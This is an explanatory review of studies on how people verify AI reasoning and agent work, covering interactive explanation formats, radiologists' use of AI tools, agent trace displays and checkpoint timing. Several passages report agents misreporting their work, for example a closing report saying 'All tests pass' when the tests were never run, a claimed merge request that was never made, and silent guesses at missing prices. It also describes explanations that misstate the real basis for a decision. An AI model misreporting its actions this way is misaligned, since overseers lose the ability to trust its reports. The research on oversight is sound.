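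In one study, 125 university students were each given ten solutions to grade-school maths problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats. One was ordinary text, and the other three were interactive and showed the reasoning as short steps of text, simplified computer code, or a diagram linking the numbers.

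| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students did better with all three interactive formats than with ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, while the differences in time were too small to be reliable. But a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study also provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues print the same overall test result for accuracy, step location and time, which is unlikely to be right for all three.

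The interactive formats also summarised the problem and gave each quantity its own colour. The benefit may have come from these additions rather than from the ability to move through the steps. Every student saw some form of reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether seeing the steps is better than seeing only the answer.

Moral questions provide a harder test, since no calculation can settle them. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one AI explanation each. The explanation argued that the behaviour in a picture and a short text was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some explanations sound, and in others they removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then asked whether the reasoning contained an error:

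| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

After allowing for false alarms, readers' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions but only 0.7 for missing steps. A missing step leaves no text to notice, unlike a contradiction, which leaves two statements that the reader can compare. Gu and colleagues' data analysts had a similar difficulty when a valid filter for "Nivea" didn't show that "Nivea Men" existed. Missing steps were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six AI models. Some readers may have failed to report a missing step because they thought it too obvious to mention, not because they were careless.

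Readers also reported errors less often when the explanation sounded more confident. They did so in 50% of explanations with cautious wording such as "might", 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording such as "clearly". These figures appear to include the sound explanations, since the average for the three flawed kinds was about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made readers less willing to object to anything, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

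Tone had no clear effect on how much readers said they trusted the system, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the problem. Flawed explanations lowered trust only among readers who noticed the error. On a seven-point scale, those readers gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while readers who missed an error gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations.

Park and colleagues asked participants whether there was an error, which probably made them more alert than someone skimming an answer at work. But the participants were lay people making moral judgements, and a lawyer reading a legal argument may be better at noticing a missing step.

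### Judging an answer wrong and finding the faulty step

A customer can see that a €400 bill for three coffees is wrong and reject it without knowing how the café's software produced it, but whoever repairs the software has to find the faulty step. A reader may also find a real mistake in the reasoning displayed with a correct answer, because the model may have fixed the mistake later or never used the faulty step.

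In Zhou and colleagues' study, students using ordinary text were noticeably better at judging whether a solution was correct than at locating the faulty step, while students using the diagram were almost equally good at both. The diagram may be especially helpful for locating errors. However, the percentages for the two tasks aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers asked for the faulty step only when a student had marked the solution wrong.

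Mistakes are much harder to find when the reasoning runs to a hundred steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that draws long reasoning as a diagram and links each step to the earlier ones it depends on. The tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims, uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow, and marks suspect steps in red.

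The developers tested the warnings on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, the tool flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. The developers accepted the false warnings because dismissing one usually takes less time than searching a long text for an unmarked error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the user can dismiss a false warning.

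Sixteen people then tried the tool on two examples. One asked how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. Early on, the model gave some statistics and marked them as uncertain. Later steps repeated them as facts without any new evidence. A participant without the relevant knowledge followed the links back from the answer and found the original note of uncertainty. He also noticed that the model had begun to consider another player, Roy White, but dropped him without making the comparison.

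Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. These ratings are opinions, and the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether people found more errors than they would have in plain text. One participant said working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Users could quickly understand factual errors when the tool supplied evidence, but they had to reconstruct the argument to understand subtle errors of logic.

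### When displayed reasoning does not match what produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. The reasoning a language model displays may not be faithful, because the model generates it as text and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons determined the answer. For example, a hiring tool might rank an applicant low because of their address but cite a lack of experience.

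Users may also see only part of the model's reasoning. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues report that in March 2026 the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries of it, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. A summary is quicker to read, but it can omit the step that contains the mistake.

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision if the explanation lets the person confirm the answer. A route through a maze is valid however the AI found it. A mathematician may guess a result by intuition and then write a sound proof that has little to do with the guess. By contrast, a list of a statistical model's thousands of weights may be perfectly faithful but useless for confirming one prediction.

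This argument holds when the steps contain enough to establish the answer, but not when they only report what the AI did. For example, a tool might write, "I compared all 40 contracts and found no other termination clause," after opening only 12 of them. The user can't discover this even by reading the explanation carefully, and has to check the contracts or a separate record of which files the tool opened. Agent traces contain many such reports.

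Unfaithful reasoning also makes the result of a check harder to interpret. An error in the steps may have had no influence on the answer, so it doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. If the reader finds no error, the answer is still doubtful unless the steps are enough to establish it. In the hiring example, a recruiter might confirm that the applicant has little experience and conclude that the ranking was fair, without considering the address.

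Some writers value transparency for reasons beyond individual decisions. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches its recommendations, because engaging critically with those recommendations can help them improve their practice. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that explanations may help people learn, debug a model or audit it. Faithfulness matters more for these other purposes. A doctor can learn medicine from any sound reason, but can learn where the tool is likely to fail only from reasons that reflect how it works.

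### How radiologists used tools that gave no reasons

Professionals also have to check the output of tools that offer no explanation. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. Over ten months, the researchers spent more than 500 hours observing the departments and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, the radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI result, which often differed from theirs, with no explanation of why.

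Radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly investigated disagreements with their AI tool, which circled possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The radiologists zoomed in on the circled area, moved through neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. In one case, the tool marked three places that a radiologist had not. After examining them, he added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this practice "AI interrogation" and found that it left radiologists more confident, even when they overruled the tool.

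Breast radiologists also had a tool that marked specific places, but they usually dismissed the marks after a brief look. They assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. After years of seeing the tool mark harmless tissue, many had concluded that it added little, and one said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

The third department estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays to investigate delays in growth. The AI tool entered its estimate directly into the draft report, and it usually differed from the radiologist's. The radiologists could not tell which bones had influenced the result. Like the breast radiologists, they did not investigate disagreements systematically. Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists in these two departments either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

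The lung department shows that people can check an answer without an explanation if they have a practical way to examine it. A circle on the CT scan showed the radiologist where to look, and the radiologist could inspect that place using many images and settings. The bone age tool, by contrast, gave only a number. In the breast department, a mark alone was not enough, because the hardest question was often whether a visible spot was malignant, and looking again might not settle that. The departments also differed in workload and in their experience with the tools, so the study cannot separate these causes.

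RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes an editorial in which the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for clearly separating the work of AI systems from that of radiologists. This separation could reduce how many disagreements radiologists have to resolve, but hospitals would still need evidence about which work the AI can do safely.

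Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether dismissing the breast tool's results helped or harmed patients, because they lacked full information on the patients' later health. In one case, a radiologist ordered more images of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged from them that the area was benign. The tool may have been right not to mark it, but without long-term results neither the radiologists nor the researchers could be sure.

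## Reviewing what an agent did after it has finished

The bone age tool gave radiologists only a number to examine. An agent usually leaves its user much more, such as a plan, a list of actions, screenshots and a closing summary. People often look at this material only after the agent has finished, because they handed over the task so they could do something else. Researchers call this post hoc review.

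*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

### Small errors in an ordinary trace

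In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as someone might at work. One task was to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Magentic-UI displayed its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

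Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them went on to get the right answer.

When an agent estimates a ticket price, the calculation multiplies any error in the estimate. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a youth ticket $30 and the passes $300, and the younger child enters free. Four visits cost 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) = $440, so the passes save $140. If the agent guesses $20 for the youth ticket, it calculates a saving of $100. The $10 error has changed the answer by $40, and the wrong answer is just as believable as the right one.

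The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

Many participants looked mainly at the final result and opened the trace only if something seemed unlikely. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Some noticed a problem but did not pursue it, including one who saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

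Reading the trace did not always help either. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart, but the cart contained two. The trace was the agent's own description of its work, so a user could find the error only by checking the cart.

The study had no comparison group, and the researchers chose tasks that the agent sometimes got wrong. The ten failures therefore show which errors people miss, but not how often people miss errors at work.

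### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people to judge finished runs, with the full trace available beside each summary. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the opening study.

The flowchart focused on the process, and for the aquarium question it might have boxes for finding the ticket prices, finding the pass price and calculating the difference. The citation display was a short text about the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third display listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that the family did not want a pass that covered guests.

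| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 |

Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers counted this as correct on questions where it was a fair conclusion.

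The ranking is suggestive at best, because each display had its own questions and only two of the three questions per display had a wrong answer. If participants caught one of those two errors every time instead of half the time, the detection rate for that display would rise by about 25 percentage points. That is almost the whole gap between the flowchart and the list of requirements, so the list may have had a higher detection rate only because one of its errors was easier to catch.

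People using the list also spent longer and opened the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). This extra effort could explain some of the list's advantage, but it cannot explain why citations did better than the flowchart, because people judging wrong answers spent less time with citations (294 seconds) than with the flowchart (427 seconds).

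### How a sensible process came to justify a wrong answer

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done the task similarly.

In the aquarium example, a reader of the flowchart can confirm that the agent needed a youth price, looked for one and used one in the calculation. The failed run included all of these steps, but the agent guessed the price because it was missing. A summary of the steps leaves out the guess, so the reader believes they have checked the work when they have checked only the plan.

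A sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong runs usually have one too. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks sensible in 95% of its correct runs and 80% of its wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should raise the reader's confidence in the answer only from 80% to about 83%. Now suppose the reader instead compares the prices in the answer with the official website, and 99% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would pass this test. Passing should raise the reader's confidence from 80% to about 98%.

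Supporting material had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others did not open every screenshot supporting a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

Removing the process caused a different problem, because participants used the process to find real errors, especially missing steps. One noticed that the agent had never read a hiking review to see whether the reviewer had a child, which the question required. One person using the list of requirements complained that the "context is very torn apart", and another could not combine the separate items into a decision. Participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight who also ranked the displays for validation put it first on average and the flowchart last.

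### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with the ordinary trace. The agent now ran on GPT-5, and half of its answers were wrong.

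The researchers report percentages and averages, from which the counts in this table follow:

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average seconds to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
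| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The detection rate was the same with both displays. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt was a useful signal to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in misplaced confidence is wide, running from almost no increase to a very large one.

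The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it was not. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to settle, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Confirming that a sum is correct can make the whole answer feel safer, even when one of the numbers in the sum is doubtful.

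The study may understate how much the interface could help at work. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, so their results would be similar whichever display they used. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life. However, the researchers wrote the lists and highlights by hand, and a real product would need software to choose which assumptions to show.

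### An editable graph of the run

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a display of the process. Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph. The boxes are operations, and the lines show how data passes between them. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, change its settings and run it again.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed two or three runs each. For some runs they had the graph, and for others only a chat window with the request, a checklist of completed steps and the final output. They also received a description of the workplace situation, so they knew what the job required. Every run contained an error, either because the agent had failed to follow the request or because the request itself was faulty.

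| Error | Recognised with chat only | Recognised with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent failed to filter out customer reviews it had already saved | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
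| All errors | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Participants using the graph also remembered more of the agent's main steps (94% compared with 78%) and answered more questions about the process correctly (82% compared with 57%).

Wu and colleagues then used screen recordings to see how people reached their judgements. Participants who only looked at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, and assumed the task had worked. The two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. Participants who cross-checked one source against another were right in 17 of 23 sessions. They might compare the request with the output, or rerun one step to see whether its result matched the final sheet.

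Cross-checking worked fairly well even without the graph, succeeding in 6 of 10 sessions, compared with 11 of 13 when the graph was available. Participants chose how to review, so those who cross-checked may have been more careful or capable. Still, the pattern fits what Gu and colleagues saw among data analysts, who used tables to check their understanding of the procedure. An error often becomes visible only as a mismatch between the graph and the output.

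### Why a process display failed in one study and helped in another

Grunde-McLaughlin's participants did worst with the flowchart, while Wu's caught over twice as many errors with a graph. Several differences between the studies could explain this apparent conflict.

The most important difference may be the baseline each display was compared with. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the baseline already included every action description and screenshot, while Wu and colleagues' baseline had only a checklist and the output. Any detailed record of the run might therefore have helped as much as the graph, which Wu and colleagues did not compare with a full written trace.

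Some errors were also easier to see in a graph than others. A missing third sheet appears as a missing branch, which is how one participant found the error. Articles going to the wrong place appear as lines leading to the wrong boxes. But a run with an estimated ticket price could produce the same graph as a run with a real one. Wu's most comparable error is the fictional place in the CV, where the graph group caught only one more than the chat group.

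Even so, a graph need not hide errors inside a step. Trace2Flow let users open each operation and see its data. Its graphs and the flowcharts both used boxes and arrows, but they were based on very different evidence. Trace2Flow built its graphs from the actions the agent had carried out, while the flowcharts summarised the agent's account of its work, including any false claims, which the researchers deliberately kept.

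Wu's participants also had a clearer standard to check against. The task description stated which books belonged on which sheet, so a reviewer could compare the graph with the description line by line. The aquarium question, by contrast, did not specify which day the family would visit or where they lived.

All of Wu's runs were wrong, so the graph could have raised the success rate just by making people more suspicious. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included correct answers, so their studies could detect when people rejected correct ones.

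Together, the results suggest that a graph helps users find missing or misdirected steps, particularly when they would otherwise see little of the process. There is much less reason to expect it to help them find a wrong fact inside a sensible step. To settle this, researchers would have to compare a graph with a full trace on the same runs, including runs with each kind of error and some with correct results.

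### Opening the pages behind an answer

Another approach is to take the reviewer straight to the evidence. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studied 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but people needed only about a quarter of those steps to see how the agent had reached its answer. The rest included loading pages, scrolling and abandoned searches.

The tool HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the important pages from an agent's work and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. One agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park instead. With HANSEL, the user sees the highlighted location, changes it to Detroit and gets new results, still filtered for students and sorted by price. An ordinary link might open the page without those settings, and the user would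 then have to recreate the search before checking it.

Fourteen participants each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and a chat display with source links for the other half. Both versions included a step-by-step trace. When participants reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the chat display, and they reported less effort with HANSEL.

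Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% with the links, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the links. These figures probably understate how many errors people noticed, because participants who spotted a mistake but failed to correct it were also counted as wrong. The study had only 14 participants, too few to establish that HANSEL improves accuracy or to rule out a useful improvement.

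Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Zhang and colleagues do not separate right decisions from wrong ones, so it is unclear how much of the increase was justified. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own investigation. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without asking whether those actions were correct. This resembles how participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies relied on a reasonable process, even though the evidence here was a live page.

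HANSEL also found only 86% of the pages that human reviewers considered important. And no selection from the pages an agent visited can include a better source that it never opened. A participant in the last of Grunde-McLaughlin's studies said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete. An empty selection can still reveal that an answer didn't come from any page the agent visited. One agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from its model's training data, so HANSEL would have had no evidence page to show.

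### Finding a fact is easier than noticing an error

Studies of other trace displays report larger gains, but their participants had a different task. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what had happened in a run, where an error was or what had caused it. They answered 95% of questions correctly with the diagram, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% with the agent's ordinary log, taking 100 seconds.

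*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared a new display with an existing dashboard. Eight participants answered factual questions about two runs, such as how long the agent spent on something or which files it produced. Accuracy was 93% with the new display and 80% with the dashboard, and the average time per question was 90 seconds with the new display and 145 with the dashboard.

In both studies, participants knew from the question what to look for. Someone asked to find the youth ticket price in a trace will soon discover that the agent estimated it, but a reviewer asked only whether the result is correct must first think to check that price. A clear layout speeds up the search once the reviewer suspects a problem, but it may do little to help the reviewer suspect one in the first place. This would explain why the displays in Grunde-McLaughlin's final study and the HANSEL study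 saved time without clearly improving accuracy.

### How plans and closing reports relate to the work

Many users read only the message the agent writes at the end, not the trace or a diagram of it. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users and found that they questioned the reliability of such summaries and wanted information based on observable actions. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the agent's stated plan and closing report with a log of its work in 5,851 real coding sessions. The surrounding software recorded the log automatically, and the agent could not rewrite it.

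On average, a report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions, and much of this low coverage is due to the reports being short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover only 7% of such a session, even if one of them described many actions, as in "I updated all the tests." In a second test, a language model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone and scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortness of a report would also limit that score.

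An agent's report can claim work that does not appear in its log. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass," but according to the log it had only searched through the test files and had never run the tests. In another, the agent reported that it had created a request to merge its changes, but the log contained no such action. Both statements describe finished results, so a reader who trusts them has no reason to look for the step that should have produced them.

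Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They sorted every planned, executed and reported action into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

where C is the share of the report's actions that also appear in the other record in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, and then reports all three steps. All three reported steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the repair score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

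The median score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and the further they departed from the plan, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). Reports were therefore least useful for learning what agents had done in the sessions where agents departed most from the plan. This is a particular risk for software developers who treat the plan as a stand-in for the work.

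Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so departing from the plan was not in itself a sign of bad work. Reviewers will raise many false alarms if they treat every abandoned step as an error, but they may not learn that a step was dropped if they rely on the agent's report.

The comparison is limited because six broad types cannot show whether an agent edited the right file, and a report may follow the plan's order while describing the outcome correctly. The researchers also used a language model to judge whether the log supported individual claims. When they checked 99 of its judgements by hand, they agreed with only 56%, and its errors usually favoured the agent. They therefore draw no conclusion about how often reports contain false claims.

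### When the standard changes during the task

All these comparisons depend on someone knowing what a correct result would be, but people often work that out while they review. In one task, aquarium ticket prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. Each choice would produce a different saving, and all are consistent with the original question. In another task, one of these three asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, received five of the six and decided that this was "probably good enough". Several participants added requirements after seeing what was available.

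*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's grading criteria as they see more outputs. Nine developers graded a language model's attempts to extract names from social media posts, while a tool called EvalGen used their grades to build automatic tests. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to discover them. Two at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. Another, who had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the original post contained only the hashtag "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

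Such a change can mean that the reviewer has understood the task better or has lowered the standard to fit what the AI produced. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, and a detection rate cannot separate them because it depends on a fixed definition of what counts as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided the problem in their two later studies by choosing questions with settled answers. This made the results measurable but removed a difficulty that their first participants had faced.

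A changed standard also affects work the reviewer has already judged. If a developer decides at the twentieth answer that hashtags are acceptable, earlier rejections for hashtags may be wrong. One developer in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an answer they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests asking people to reassess outputs after they change their criteria, but cautions that more time may not always settle the criteria, since they depend partly on the outputs that come in.

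Agents have difficulty with changing instructions. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on tasks in which a simulated user revised or withdrew requirements during a conversation. The models fully solved 58% to 64% of the cases when they received the final version of the task in a single message, but only 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most revisions. In a separate comparison, extra messages without revisions lowered the average score from 0.78 to 0.73, while conversations with revisions lowered it to 0.47, so length alone did not explain the loss.

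The conversations were artificial and contained many deliberate distractions, so the drop in ordinary use is probably smaller. But the error can be hard to see when reviewing the work afterward. If a user first asks for weekend prices and later changes this to weekdays, an answer based on weekend prices still matches something the user requested, and a trace of the agent carefully following the old instruction will look reasonable. The reviewer has to compare the result with the latest version of the request, taking into account anything the user withdrew.

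## Building the check into the steps of the work

When someone reviews an agent's work only at the end, a mistake in the second step may already have spoiled everything after it. People can avoid this by checking during the work, but every check takes time. At each step, they must also choose whether to judge what the AI has produced or work through the problem themselves with the AI's help.

### How often to check

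Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, its chance of getting all ten steps of a task right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Over 50 steps, this falls to 36%.

Suppose a check takes c minutes, each step goes wrong with probability q, and redoing a step takes r minutes. If a person checks after every k steps, checking costs c/k minutes per step. When a step goes wrong, the agent has to redo it and every later step up to the check. The error is about equally likely to be in any of the k steps, so on average the agent redoes (k + 1)/2 of them. The expected cost per step is therefore

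c/k + q × r × (k + 1)/2

The first part falls as checks become rarer, and the second part rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/k² + qr/2, is zero, which gives

k = √(2c / (q × r))

For example, if a check takes 5 minutes, redoing a step takes 10 minutes and 2% of steps go wrong, the best interval between checks is √50, or about 7 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking (minutes per step) | Redoing (minutes per step) | Total |
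|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 2.07 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 2.35 |

The exact interval matters little, since checking every 5 or every 10 steps adds only about 6% more overhead than checking every 7. The best interval grows with the square root of the average number of steps between errors, so an agent that made a tenth as many errors would need a check about every 22 steps, not every 70.

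This illustration assumes that errors are rare and independent, that a check takes equally long however many steps it covers, and that every check finds the error. The last assumption is the least realistic. If each check had a 50% chance of catching an error, the same reasoning would give an interval of about 4 steps. But this assumes that each check is independent of the previous ones, and someone who misses an estimated ticket price once because the process looks sensible will probably miss it again. More frequent checks would then take more time without catching the error.

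### When an agent should stop and ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) made a fuller version of this calculation for agents that ask users to confirm the work so far. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually looked at the final result first. If it seemed wrong, they went through the run from the beginning, found the first faulty step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. But one participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

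The most common error was that an agent listed one action but carried out another. In one run, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

Zhou and colleagues built a model from these observations that includes the time it takes to find the faulty step. Each step can have its own reliability and time requirements. The model works backwards from the final check, choosing the checkpoints that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, it placed checks closer together around those four.

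When all 16 steps in the model were equally reliable, the best plan was to check after nearly every step at 70% reliability or below, but only once, at the end, at 99%. The simple formula gives a similar answer. If a check takes 10 seconds and redoing a step takes another 10, the best interval at 99% reliability is about 14 steps.

The researchers then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and six of each person's seven runs contained an error. Participants took an average of 229 seconds per task with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints.

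Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, so the average time saved depends on the mix of error positions the researchers chose. Each check was also 38% quicker than a check at the end, because participants had to consider only the most recent steps.

These results concern speed, not how many errors people catch. In the model, a person who looks at a wrong step will recognise it, but in the first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs. Two of these runs involved hotel bookings with no clear right answer, for example because one hotel was slightly more expensive but had better transport. In the other three, participants saw that something was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself, so they overlooked the original mistake.

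The simulated agent was also much less reliable than current agents are on such short tasks. At the error rates the researchers used, only about a third of runs would be error-free. Under their model, a better agent would often need only one check at the end. But the best interval between checks depends on the reliability of each step, not on the length of the task. At 99% reliability per step, an agent still has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and the simple formula still gives an interval of about 14 steps.

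Users may not be good at choosing the interval between checks themselves. Many participants thought filling a shopping cart was trivial and needed few checks, but agents often failed at it.

The model measures losses only in time. An agent can redo a spreadsheet but can't unsend an email, so Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. They also recommend letting users review the plan before work begins, as some coding agents do, because early errors often come from poorly communicated goals.

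### Reasoning forward and reasoning back

Even in a well-timed check, a person has to judge work they didn't do. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Recommendations* that this pushes people to reason backward. A doctor reasons backward when software suggests pneumonia and she searches the patient's chart for reasons to accept or reject it. She reasons forward when she starts from the symptoms and works out what could be causing them. If she reasons backward, she may consider only what the software took into account.

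Process-oriented support aims to keep people reasoning forward. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should help with the parts of a task that users find hardest, which designers have to discover for each job. They describe a system that takes pathologists to regions of a huge image that might contain a tumour but doesn't reveal whether the AI classified them as tumour, so the pathologist still makes the judgement.

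This kind of support can include recommendations, but they should come only after the person has formed an opinion, so that the person can check it against them.

### Pilots looking for another airport

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport when they couldn't continue to their destination. All of them had a table showing the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel for nearby airports, but the tool came in four versions, each used by eight pilots:

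- **No AI:** the table alone, available once the emergency began.
- **Recommendations:** up to three suggested airports, also shown only in an emergency.
- **Continuous hints:** coloured highlights that pointed out possible problems at each airport, both in normal flight and in an emergency, without recommending one.
- **Both:** hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

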